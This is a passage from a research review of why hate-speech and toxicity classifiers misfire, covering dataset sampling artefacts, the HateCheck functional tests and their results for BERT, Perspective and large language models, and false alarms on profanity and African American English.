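A post with this word is 7.5 times as likely to be hateful as the average post (75% against 10%). The highest possible PMI in this dataset is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, for a word that occurs only in hateful posts. A word that occurs just once, in a hateful post, also reaches that maximum, so PMI is unreliable for rare words.

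A classifier learns the same association. A logistic regression model with this word as its only feature, trained without a penalty on large weights, would have a bias of about −2.35 and a weight of about +3.45. It would score posts with the word 0.75 and all others 0.09, the shares of hateful posts in each group of the training data. With more features, the model divides the weight among words that tend to occur together.

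Because the calculation uses only counts, a slur and the word "football" would get the same PMI, and in this simple model the same weight, if they appeared in the same numbers of hateful and harmless posts.

### Topic words and prolific authors

The word "football" became a sign of abuse in one widely used dataset. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected by searching for terms likely to accompany abuse. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. The ten words most strongly associated with abuse, measured by pointwise mutual information, included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In Founta's dataset, which is closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, swear words or slurs.

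The researchers trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most about 5% were. Even if it caught every abusive tweet, more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

Removing 25 topic words from the original dataset and retraining the classifier lowered its F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3, so the search terms had also served as clues.

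Authors can have a similar effect. Two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in this dataset, and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on such data by learning one person's favourite topics and phrases.

Wiegand and colleagues also compared six datasets by the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The share was 65% to 77% in three datasets that began with a random sample and then added likely abuse, and 33% to 51% in three whose creators chose the topics. So searching for slurs leaves out implicit hate, while searching for topics can bring in more of it but makes harmless topic words look like signs of hate. The datasets also come from different sites and use different definitions, so sampling may explain only part of the gap.

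### Group names in toxic comments

A word can become associated with abuse even when nobody searched for it to collect the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Models trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

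The researchers counted how often each of 51 group names and similar terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. Dividing a term's share in toxic comments by its share in all comments gives the fraction inside the PMI formula. The last column below shows the PMI calculated from their rounded figures.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
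| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | −0.2 |

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the share was similar in the training set, roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model can lower its training loss by raising the score of every comment that contains the word.

The models were neural networks that could take context into account, but Dixon and colleagues argue that they overgeneralised because the training data had too few harmless comments with these words to penalise them for it. Comment length may have made the problem worse. Toxic comments tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in both length and vocabulary.

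### Three datasets compared

The way posts are collected affects how many of them contain a keyword and how well a keyword predicts the label. Yin and Zubiaga call these properties keyword intensity and keyword dependency, and they count any slur or swear word on their lists as a keyword. They measured both properties in Davidson's and Founta's datasets and in AbuseEval, whose tweets came partly from searches for ordinary phrases such as "you are" and "gun control". The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

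| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Abusive posts without one | Harmless posts with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 15% | 74% | 6% |
| Davidson | 99% | 1.5% | 96% |
| Founta | 32% | 46% | 8% |

"Abusive" means hateful in Davidson's and Founta's datasets but covers other deliberate abuse in AbuseEval, so the middle column is only a rough comparison.

The researchers measured dependency with the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed counts with those expected if keywords and labels were unrelated. The statistic was 57,343 for Founta, 1,831 for AbuseEval and 619 for Davidson. Chi-squared grows with the number of posts, and Founta's dataset is by far the largest. Dividing by the number of posts and taking the square root corrects for this and gives a scale from 0 to 1. The results are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.16, so the order of the datasets stays the same.

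Davidson's dataset has the most keywords but the weakest association between keywords and labels. Nearly every tweet contains a keyword, so the presence of one barely helps predict the label, though particular slurs can still be strong predictors.

Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each of the three datasets. All three versions tended to label abuse without keywords as harmless. They also flagged harmless posts that contained keywords, but less often. The version trained on Davidson's tweets did this much less than the other two, probably because it had 3,992 harmless tweets with keywords to learn from. Tweets collected by searching for slurs can therefore teach a classifier that slurs and swear words have harmless uses, if annotators label them carefully, but they include little implicit hate.

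The researchers also tested each version on the other datasets. The F1 scores below are averages over three labels (abusive, offensive and harmless), on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training dataset | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 63 | 47 | 58 |
| Davidson | 48 | 75 | 63 |
| Founta | 54 | 58 | 74 |

Every version did best on the dataset it was trained on. The largest drop was 27 points, when the Davidson version was tested on AbuseEval. Keywords are only part of the reason for these drops, because the datasets also define abuse differently.

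### Why an ordinary test set hides the fault

Researchers usually set aside a random part of a dataset for testing, so the test posts share the search terms, topics, authors and labelling habits of the training posts. In the PMI example, a rule that flags every post with the word has a precision of 75% on the training posts and should have about the same on the test posts. If only 5% of posts with that word on the platform are hateful, the rule's precision there will be 5%, but researchers could not tell this from the test result.

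The football classifier could have had an F1 of 80.5 because Wiegand and colleagues tested it on held-out tweets from the same dataset, where "football" predicted abuse. When they trained on this dataset and tested on five others, F1 was between 53 and 62.

Dixon and colleagues showed this more directly by training a second model after adding harmless text containing the affected group names to the training data, a remedy discussed later. The sum of the differences in false positive rate between group names fell by 29%. AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, barely changed on the ordinary test set, going from 0.960 to 0.959. Those two AUC scores alone would have given no reason to prefer the second model.

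Classifiers also score much higher on research datasets than on random posts. Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Over many models and languages, it averaged 40% on research datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. Some of this gap would appear even if the classifiers had the same error rates on both, because precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. A classifier that catches 60% of hateful posts and flags 2% of harmless ones has a precision of 77% when a tenth of posts are hateful, but 17% when 0.7% are.

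Rarity does not explain everything. Across the 12 languages and countries, performance was better where research datasets covered the same targets of hate as the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled posts available. With only 12 cases, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the view that a larger dataset helps little if it contains the wrong posts.

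### When words change meaning

Even a well-sampled dataset records how people used words at a particular time. *HALTT* is a lexicon of 19 English words, such as "snowflake" and "curry", that gained an insulting sense and kept a harmless one. Franzese and colleagues started with more than 21,000 entries from nine lists. They narrowed these down using dictionary definitions, language models, newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024, and checked the final candidates by hand.

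The list gives examples of such words but does not show how common they are. Repeated runs of the same language model shared only about 20% of their selections. All 19 words moved from harmless to insulting, the opposite direction from reclaimed slurs. The researchers attribute this pattern to their sources, since old newspapers seldom printed insults.

A classifier can use context to separate the two senses of "snowflake" only if its training posts include both. Ali and colleagues report that the accuracy of models from Davidson's study fell from 90% to 76% on a newer set of posts. New posts can also differ in topic and labelling, so changes in language may explain only part of the drop.

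In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on hateful posts fell over the period for most models, including the best, GPT-4o, which dropped from 76 to 60. They suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

The published scores also fit a simpler explanation, that hateful posts became rarer in the data, which tends to lower F1 on those posts. One small model labeled practically every post harmless, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 67 to 83, which implies that their share of the data grew from about 50% to about 71%. GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The yearly scores are therefore weak evidence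 that new meanings caused more misses.

A different experiment in the same study gives better evidence that unfamiliar words affect how models label a sentence. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence used an established word, and the other used a synonym that was either a recent coinage or an old word in a new sense. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%.

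Some newer datasets try to address both sampling and time. *ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, sampled across classifier scores and dates to reduce the influence of keywords. Its annotators marked implicit hate and the rhetorical strategy behind it. Yin and Zubiaga warn that selecting posts by an existing classifier's scores can carry biases from that classifier's training data into the new dataset.

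## Tests with sentences that share words but differ in meaning

When test posts come from the same collection as the training posts, a classifier can score well by relying on words common to both. Researchers can expose this by writing test sentences that share words but differ in meaning. If a classifier flags both "I hate [group]" and "Nobody should hate [group]", it has probably reacted to the words they share. HateCheck consists of sentences written for such comparisons, and researchers have run it on systems from BERT to the large language models of 2026.

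### Building HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues used earlier research and their own interviews to list 59 things a classifier should be able to do, such as recognising a reclaimed slur. They interviewed staff of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate, and asked, among other things, what moderation systems get wrong. They kept 29 of the 59 items, each with its own test. They left out anything that required images, languages other than English or the rest of a conversation, and anything on which people disagree about the right label.

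Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones. The researchers wrote each harmless sentence as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. "I love [group]" differs from "I hate [group]" by one word. "No [group] deserves to die" uses the language of a death wish to reject one. Sentences in the counter-speech tests quote or mention a hateful statement to condemn it, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting".

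Most of the sentences come from 460 templates with a gap for a group name or slur. Filling the gaps for seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) gave 3,495 sentences, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. The average sentence has about nine words. The researchers removed the 22 sentences on which too few of the five annotators agreed, along with all others from the same templates. This left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 harmless.

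### Four systems in 2020 and 2021

The researchers tested two versions of BERT, one fine-tuned on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used its score for attacks on someone's identity, with a threshold of 0.5. Only about one in twenty of the tweets used to train BERT was hateful, so the researchers gave errors on hateful tweets more weight during training, which also encourages a model to flag more text as hateful.

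The table gives the share of sentences that each system labelled correctly in 14 of the 29 tests.

| Test | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | | |
| Open dislike of a group | 140 | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Implicit derogation | 140 | 71% | 61% | 85% |
| Slurs | 144 | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Negated positive statements | 140 | 85% | 61% | 96% |
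| **Harmless** | | | | |
| Dislike of objects | 65 | 88% | 85% | 95% |
| Profanity | 100 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Abuse of individuals | 65 | 28% | 55% | 85% |
| Abuse of other groups, such as professions | 62 | 35% | 60% | 63% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 126 | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 22% | 53% | 54% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Negated hate | 133 | 13% | 12% | 4% |
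| Counter-speech quoting hate | 173 | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Counter-speech mentioning hate | 141 | 29% | 30% | 18% |

"Harmless" here includes abuse that is not hate speech, such as "You make me sick".

All three systems usually classified dislike of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", as non-hateful, and almost always did the same for harmless profanity. They did much worse when a hostile phrase appeared near a person, a group name or a negation. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged most insults aimed at one person, as well as 79% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]". Negated hate was the hardest test for all three, which fits the difficulty word-based models have with negation, although BERT can in principle represent it.

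The same systems caught 89% to 99% of sentences that openly expressed hatred or disgust for a group, but only 61% to 85% of those that insulted it by implication, for example by saying that its members belong in a zoo.

### Comparing hateful and harmless sentences

A system may score high on one test only because it flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. A better check is whether it flags hateful sentences more often than similar harmless ones. The table below uses the same results, and each cell gives the share of hateful sentences flagged, followed by the share of harmless sentences flagged.

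| Sentences compared | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and harmless profanity | 83% / 1% | 73% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 1% / 0% |
| Hating and praising a group | 89% / 78% | 91% / 47% | 99% / 46% | 8% / 0% |
| Hateful and harmless negation | 85% / 87% | 61% / 88% | 96% / 96% | 3% / 4% |
| Hateful and reclaimed slurs | 60% / 60% | 41% / 67% | 66% / 72% | 50% / 81% |

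Perspective and both BERT models separated hateful from harmless profanity very well. But Perspective flagged 96% of sentences like "[Group] lives do not matter" and 96% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", so its flags did not distinguish them. None of the four systems flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones. The hateful sentences use slurs for all seven groups, while the reclaimed ones use only five slurs, so the slur tests are not exact pairs.

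SiftNinja labelled 87% of the harmless sentences correctly, far more than the other systems, including 100% of those with profanity, abuse of individuals, and neutral or positive statements about groups. These scores mean little because it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences, and a program that never flagged anything would get 100% on every harmless test. Similarly, its 96% on harmless sentences that negate hate does not show that it can handle negation, since it also failed to flag 97% of the hateful sentences with negation. The main exception to its low flagging rate was slurs, where it flagged half of the hateful uses and most of the reclaimed ones. It also flagged 20% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, but only 8% of the sentences openly expressing dislike of a group.

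Overall accuracy is also a poor guide on HateCheck. Because 69% of the sentences are hateful, a program that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time, more often than either BERT model (63% and 60%). Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on hateful sentences and the accuracy on harmless ones, so flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 50%. The BERT models score 56% and 57%, Perspective 69% and SiftNinja 48%.

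### The effect of training data

The two BERT models have the same design, so the differences between them come mainly from their training tweets. The model trained on Davidson's tweets did not flag 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of a slur for Black people, while the one trained on Founta's flagged all 19. This fits the datasets, whose annotators treated reclaimed slurs differently. But the Davidson model also flagged all 47 sentences with slurs reclaimed by gay people. It seems to have learned that particular slurs can be harmless, but not what makes a use harmless.

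The templates also allow comparisons between target groups. The Davidson model was right on only 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. Most of these sentences are hateful, so the model must have missed more than half of the hate against women, even if it got every harmless sentence wrong. The Founta model was least accurate on sentences about disabled people (37%), followed by women (52%). Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

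### What passing a test shows

The good results for dislike of objects come from only 65 sentences, of which Perspective labelled 62 correctly. If these were a random sample of such complaints, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 98%. At 87%, it would wrongly flag about one such complaint in eight.

The sentences about objects and those with harmless profanity also contain no group names. A classifier that flagged only texts containing both a hostile word and a group name would therefore pass both tests, even if it ignored what the sentences mean. One of the earlier bag-of-words examples works this way and, like the systems in HateCheck, flags texts that condemn hate. Röttger and colleagues did not test a bag-of-words model, so their results do not show how much BERT's use of context helped.

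The HateCheck paper notes that a good result on one of its tests shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it can generally tell dislike from hate. The test sentences are short, have no surrounding conversation, and mostly come from a few hundred templates. Hate is also far rarer on real platforms than in HateCheck, so the tests cannot be used to estimate what share of a platform's flags would be wrong. Failures are more informative, because a classifier that flags "No [group] deserves to die" has made a clear mistake on an easy sentence.

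### More natural sentences

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to replace the stiff templates with sentences written by GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI. They prompted it to write 40 sentences for each combination of test and group, leaving out the tests for misspellings. A second model checked whether each sentence fitted its test, and 4,731 of the 5,874 passed. The new sentences were more varied and included claims specific to particular groups, whereas a template uses the same accusation for every group.

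HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, did worse on the new sentences than on the original HateCheck in 10 of the 13 hateful tests, and by about 30 points in three of them. Many of the sentences it missed contained no slurs or profanity, such as one saying that women should look for a husband instead of a career. But in 7 of the 11 harmless tests, it did worse on HateCheck. Its average score for hateful sentences was 0.91 on HateCheck and 0.77 on the new set, and for harmless sentences it was 0.63 and 0.36.

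HateBERT therefore gave HateCheck's sentences higher scores whether they were hateful or not, probably because their wording is blunter. This suggests that HateCheck can overstate both how much hate a classifier catches and how often it raises false alarms. The new sentences are not real posts either, and some are mislabeled. Annotators who checked the sentences about trans people and those about no protected group agreed with the intended label for about 93% of them. One sentence labeled as non-hateful abuse of a non-protected group calls for eradicating all heterosexuals, although HateCheck's definition of protected groups covers sexual orientation.

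Jin and colleagues also tried a version of HateBERT trained on a large collection of implicit hate, but the training did not carry over to a different collection. The model labelled most of the sentences harmless, and its F1, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, fell from 0.70 to 0.33.

### Other languages

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose groups relevant to each language, such as lower-caste people for Hindi. The 36,582 sentences include no reclaimed slurs or harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

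XLM-T, a multilingual transformer fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts, correctly labelled between 49% (Hindi) and 88% (Polish) of the sentences about disliked objects. So the finding that classifiers mostly handle dislike of things does not hold for every language. The model correctly labelled 10% to 44% of the negated hate, depending on the language, and only 19% in Portuguese, even though it was trained on Portuguese posts.

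*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to languages of Southeast Asia. In its Tamil results, Google's Gemini caught all the open expressions of strong dislike for a group and 93% of the implicit derogation. OpenAI's o3 caught 79% of each, and a DeepSeek model caught 55% and 29%. These figures cover only hateful sentences, so a model that flags too much can still score well.

### ChatGPT in 2023

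Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran the English and multilingual tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their prompt contained a definition close to HateCheck's and asked for a yes or no. In English, the model labelled 99.7% of the hateful sentences and 78.6% of the harmless ones correctly, a balanced accuracy of 89%. (The study calls these two figures F1 scores, but the results of the individual tests show that they are shares of correct labels.)

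ChatGPT improved most over the earlier systems on negation, where it labelled 91% of the harmless sentences correctly. It also labelled every sentence about a disliked object correctly. Counter-speech remained hard. ChatGPT correctly labelled 41% of the sentences that quoted hate and 60% of those that mentioned it.

The model did worse on harmless sentences in other languages. It correctly labelled only 34% of the negated hate in Hindi and only 1% of the Arabic counter-speech that quoted hate, but at least 80% of the sentences expressing dislike of objects in every language. Some of the errors were refusals. In Arabic, the model gave no label for 19% of the harmless sentences with profanity.

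Das and colleagues also ran a related test in which emojis replaced words. ChatGPT correctly classified 95% of 20 sentences like "I hate pizza", with an emoji replacing the food, but only 40% of 50 sentences like "I want to kill all bigots", with a knife emoji replacing the verb. The sentences about bigots count as harmless because bigots are not a protected group, although a platform might well remove them as threats.

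### Smaller open models

Later studies tested open models that are small enough for researchers to run themselves. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL with many definitions of hate speech in the prompt. The table gives each model's share of correct labels, averaged over the prompts, next to ChatGPT's results.

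| Test | ChatGPT (2023) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of objects | 100% | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| Abuse of individuals | 58% | 38% | 66% | 56% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 75% | 29% | 95% | 52% |
| Negated hate | 91% | 63% | 92% | 78% |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | 41% | 6% | 23% | 15% |
| Implicit derogation (hateful) | 97% | 95% | 58% | 71% |

Llama flagged too many sentences and Mistral too few. Mistral did well on reclaimed slurs partly because it flagged too few slurs overall, missing 39% of the hateful ones. Yet it wrongly flagged 77% of counter-speech (sentences that quoted hate to condemn it) and correctly flagged only 58% of sentences that insulted a group by implication. Melis and colleagues take the errors on counter-speech as a sign that language models still rely on particular words or sentence structures.

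### How the definition changes the errors

Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech, broke them into 14 elements and recombined these into new definitions. One optional sentence was that hate speech can be implicit. Another was that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even if they are offensive.

Llama did worse overall on HateCheck with every definition tested than with none. Without a definition, it mislabelled 48% of the harmless sentences that resemble hate. That share rose to 60% with the best basic definition and to 67% with the added sentence about implicit hate. That sentence reduced the misses on indirectly phrased hate, but these were already below 2%. Replacing it with the sentence about exceptions lowered the false alarms to 54%.

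For Mistral, the definition with exceptions reduced the error rate on the misleading harmless sentences from 35% with no definition to 23%, but raised the miss rate on indirectly phrased hate from 19% to at least 27%. The definition that mentioned implicit hate reduced both rates, to 28% and 16% respectively. A definition can therefore reduce both false alarms and misses, but its effect depends on the model.

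Of the seven definitions of hate speech in Dragomir's bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (2026), the one based on Croatian criminal law gave Llama 3 8B its highest false positive rate and Qwen 2.5 7B its lowest. Llama flagged 47% of the harmless sentences and missed 2% of the hateful ones, while Qwen flagged 21% of the harmless sentences and missed 18% of the hateful ones.

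One of the seven definitions explicitly excluded statements that criticise hateful content. With this definition, Llama's accuracy on counter-speech quoting hate was 22%, up from 3% with the most basic definition. Its best result on that test was 34%, with a definition based on Reddit's rules. Its accuracy on the sentences about objects was much higher, between 83% and 97% depending on the definition.

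Llama mislabelled 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen mislabelled 228. For each model, more than half of these sentences were counter-speech. Dragomir concludes that such errors come from the models and not just from unclear instructions. Both are small models from 2024, so the results do not show whether larger or newer models make the same errors.

### Current models

The newest results are much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. When the prompt gave no definition, their balanced accuracy was between 95% and 97%. MiniMax, the lowest of the four, correctly labelled 84% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, compared with 41% for ChatGPT in 2023. In some of the 27 cases it got wrong, its explanation correctly described the sentence as quoting someone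 but still gave the quoted words as the problem. Reclaimed slurs also still caused some false alarms, accounting for 8 of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that GLM flagged.

The improvement may be partly due to language models having been trained on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for years. Melis and colleagues suspected this of Llama 3.

All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, almost ten times the number Wang and Song would expect if the models' errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets not protected under HateCheck's definition of hate speech, such as "You are human garbage". The models were given no definition in this experiment, so these errors may reflect a broader definition than HateCheck's, which makes them weak evidence of keyword sensitivity.

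The models also mistook some hate for ordinary dislike. Wang and Song compared results on 325 hateful templates across the seven groups, changing only the group name. Hy4 missed 32 of the sentences about women, a rate 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike". Its explanations showed a similar contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women but caught for other groups, though a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

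Some of the difference may come from how people use these words. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's group. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore less clearly an attack on women, and not flagging it may be reasonable under HateCheck's definition. But this does not explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about the whole group.

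Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, changes small enough to be due to chance. With the definition, Hy4's excess of misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, which is on the list.

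## False alarms in real posts: dislike, profanity, reclaimed slurs and quoted hate

In HateCheck, the classifiers mostly recognized complaints about objects and harmless swearing as non-hateful, but they wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs and quoted hate. Studies of real posts find similar weaknesses, but classifiers for offensive or toxic language in general also often flag swearing.

### Everyday dislike

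"I hate it when" and "makes me sick" usually express annoyance at a situation, but a classifier may react to "hate" or "sick".

*Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) describes false alarms in a search of Twitter and Whisper, an app for anonymous posts. The researchers considered searching for "I" followed by a verb of hatred and any other word, but this returned posts such as "I really hate owing people favors". So they limited the target to the form "[one word] people" and removed negated phrases such as "I don't hate" by hand. This pattern would still match "I hate slow people".

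Trained classifiers make similar mistakes. *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a report on an entry in a competition to detect offensive language, gives an example. The system flagged a tweet that began "Damn, don't you just hate it when" and joked about food getting in the way of "killing titans". It isn't clear which word was responsible, since "damn" and "killing" could also have raised the score.

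Human annotators can make the same error. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found a tweet labeled toxic in Founta's dataset that began "I can't stand a bad texter" and contained a mild swear word.

These are only individual examples. Researchers have rarely measured how often classifiers flag idioms of dislike in real posts, possibly because they usually collect data by searching for slurs and insults. HateCheck's sentences about disliked objects are artificial, but they are better evidence than these anecdotes.

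### Swearing in praise and complaint

People also swear to emphasise praise or surprise. To test how Perspective handles this use, the data-labelling company Surge AI collected 500 real posts with harmless profanity and 500 with toxic profanity. Perspective gave 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones a toxicity score above 0.9. At that threshold, about 41% of its flags would be wrong, even though half of the posts were toxic.

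In one of the company's examples, a post that used two swear words to praise a new album scored 0.93, and a version without them scored 0.25. Perspective told annotators not to count profanity used positively as toxic, so the high score is an error by the tool's own standard. But Surge AI chose the posts and sells labelling services, so the 61% is not a reliable estimate for all harmless swearing on a platform.

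In a second measurement, Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on tweets from Founta's dataset and tested it on 12,893 others. They combined the labels "hateful" and "abusive" into a single toxic label.

| Tweets containing | Tweets in test | Share of harmless ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group names | 602 | 10% |
| Slurs and similar terms | 553 | 86% |
| Swear words | 3,236 | 65% |

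The second column includes toxic tweets. The result for slurs is based on very few harmless tweets, as the published rates are consistent with 12 errors among 14. The F1 score for tweets with swear words implies that at most about 250 of the 3,236 were labelled harmless. A classifier could therefore do very well on this dataset by flagging every tweet that contains a swear word. Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the test set, so the classifier may have been right to flag some of the tweets counted as false alarms.

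A BERT model trained on the same dataset passed all of HateCheck's tests for harmless profanity, probably because its developers trained it to detect only hate, while Zhou's team also counted abuse. In the dataset's tweets, a swear word is a strong sign of abuse but a much weaker sign of hostility towards a protected group.

Several smaller error analyses also attribute false alarms to swearing. The Hitachi report found swear words in 86 of its system's false alarms, or 28%. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the false alarms on one test set. But these shares do not show that swearing caused the errors, because profanity could be just as common in the harmless posts that were not flagged.

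Removing the suspect word and scoring the text again is a better test. In *Offensive Language Detection on Twitter* (2022), removing "wtf" from a short tweet lowered a profanity checker's score from 57% to 12%. The study's main classifier also flagged a remark that some cameras "suck" when zoomed in but are otherwise great.

Praise can contain several misleading cues. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* describes a misclassified tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly gay actor. The tweet contained "damn good actor", the word "gay" and a reclaimed slur, all used approvingly.

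### African American English

African American English is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Some words that outsiders may find offensive are ordinary in the dialect, including a reclaimed slur that friends use in greetings. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. Replacing "him" with "his ass", which means the same thing in the dialect, raised the score to 95%.

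The researchers trained one neural network on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's. They estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. They call the comparison group "White-aligned" English. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly gave a tweet the label in the second column.

| Dataset | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
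|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The largest gaps are in the labels for offensive and abusive language. Error rates for the hate label are low, and in Davidson's data the gap is reversed. The 46.3% is the share of tweets not labeled offensive that the classifier called offensive, so it can include hateful tweets as well as harmless ones. The study gives good evidence that classifiers apply the offensive and abusive labels too readily to the dialect, but much weaker evidence that they mistake it for hate speech.

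The dialect model also relies on words, so it may assign tweets to African American English partly because they contain words that raise a classifier's score. To avoid this problem, Sap and colleagues used 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their race. On average, the classifier trained on Davidson's data gave Black authors' tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. These tweets had no human labels, so treating the gap as bias requires assuming that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

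*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The problem remained with RoBERTa. Zhou's version flagged 12.6% of tweets by Black authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors in a sample of 12,000 from the same survey.

A classifier that rarely mislabels posts as hateful can still produce many false alarms. Dees applied a small version of BERT, trained on Davidson's data, to 1.1 million tweets in African American English and checked about 500 that it had labelled hateful. Only 109 were hateful, while 220 were offensive but not hateful and 170 were neither. One of the harmless tweets used a reclaimed slur to describe some hungry young men. Forms of this slur appeared in 38% of the wrong predictions in the wider sample, which also included tweets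 the model had labelled offensive or neither.

### What annotators know about the author

Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels depend on what annotators are told. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race.

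Workers in the first group answered "yes" in 42.5% of their ratings when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The share fell to 33.1% with information about dialect and 30.1% with instructions about race. Workers were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves when they considered the author's race, but information about dialect alone had no statistically significant effect on those answers.

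The experiment shows that annotators' labels depend partly on who they think is speaking, but it doesn't establish which labels are correct. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings from speakers of the dialect would have been a better standard.

### Reclaimed slurs in LGBTQ speech

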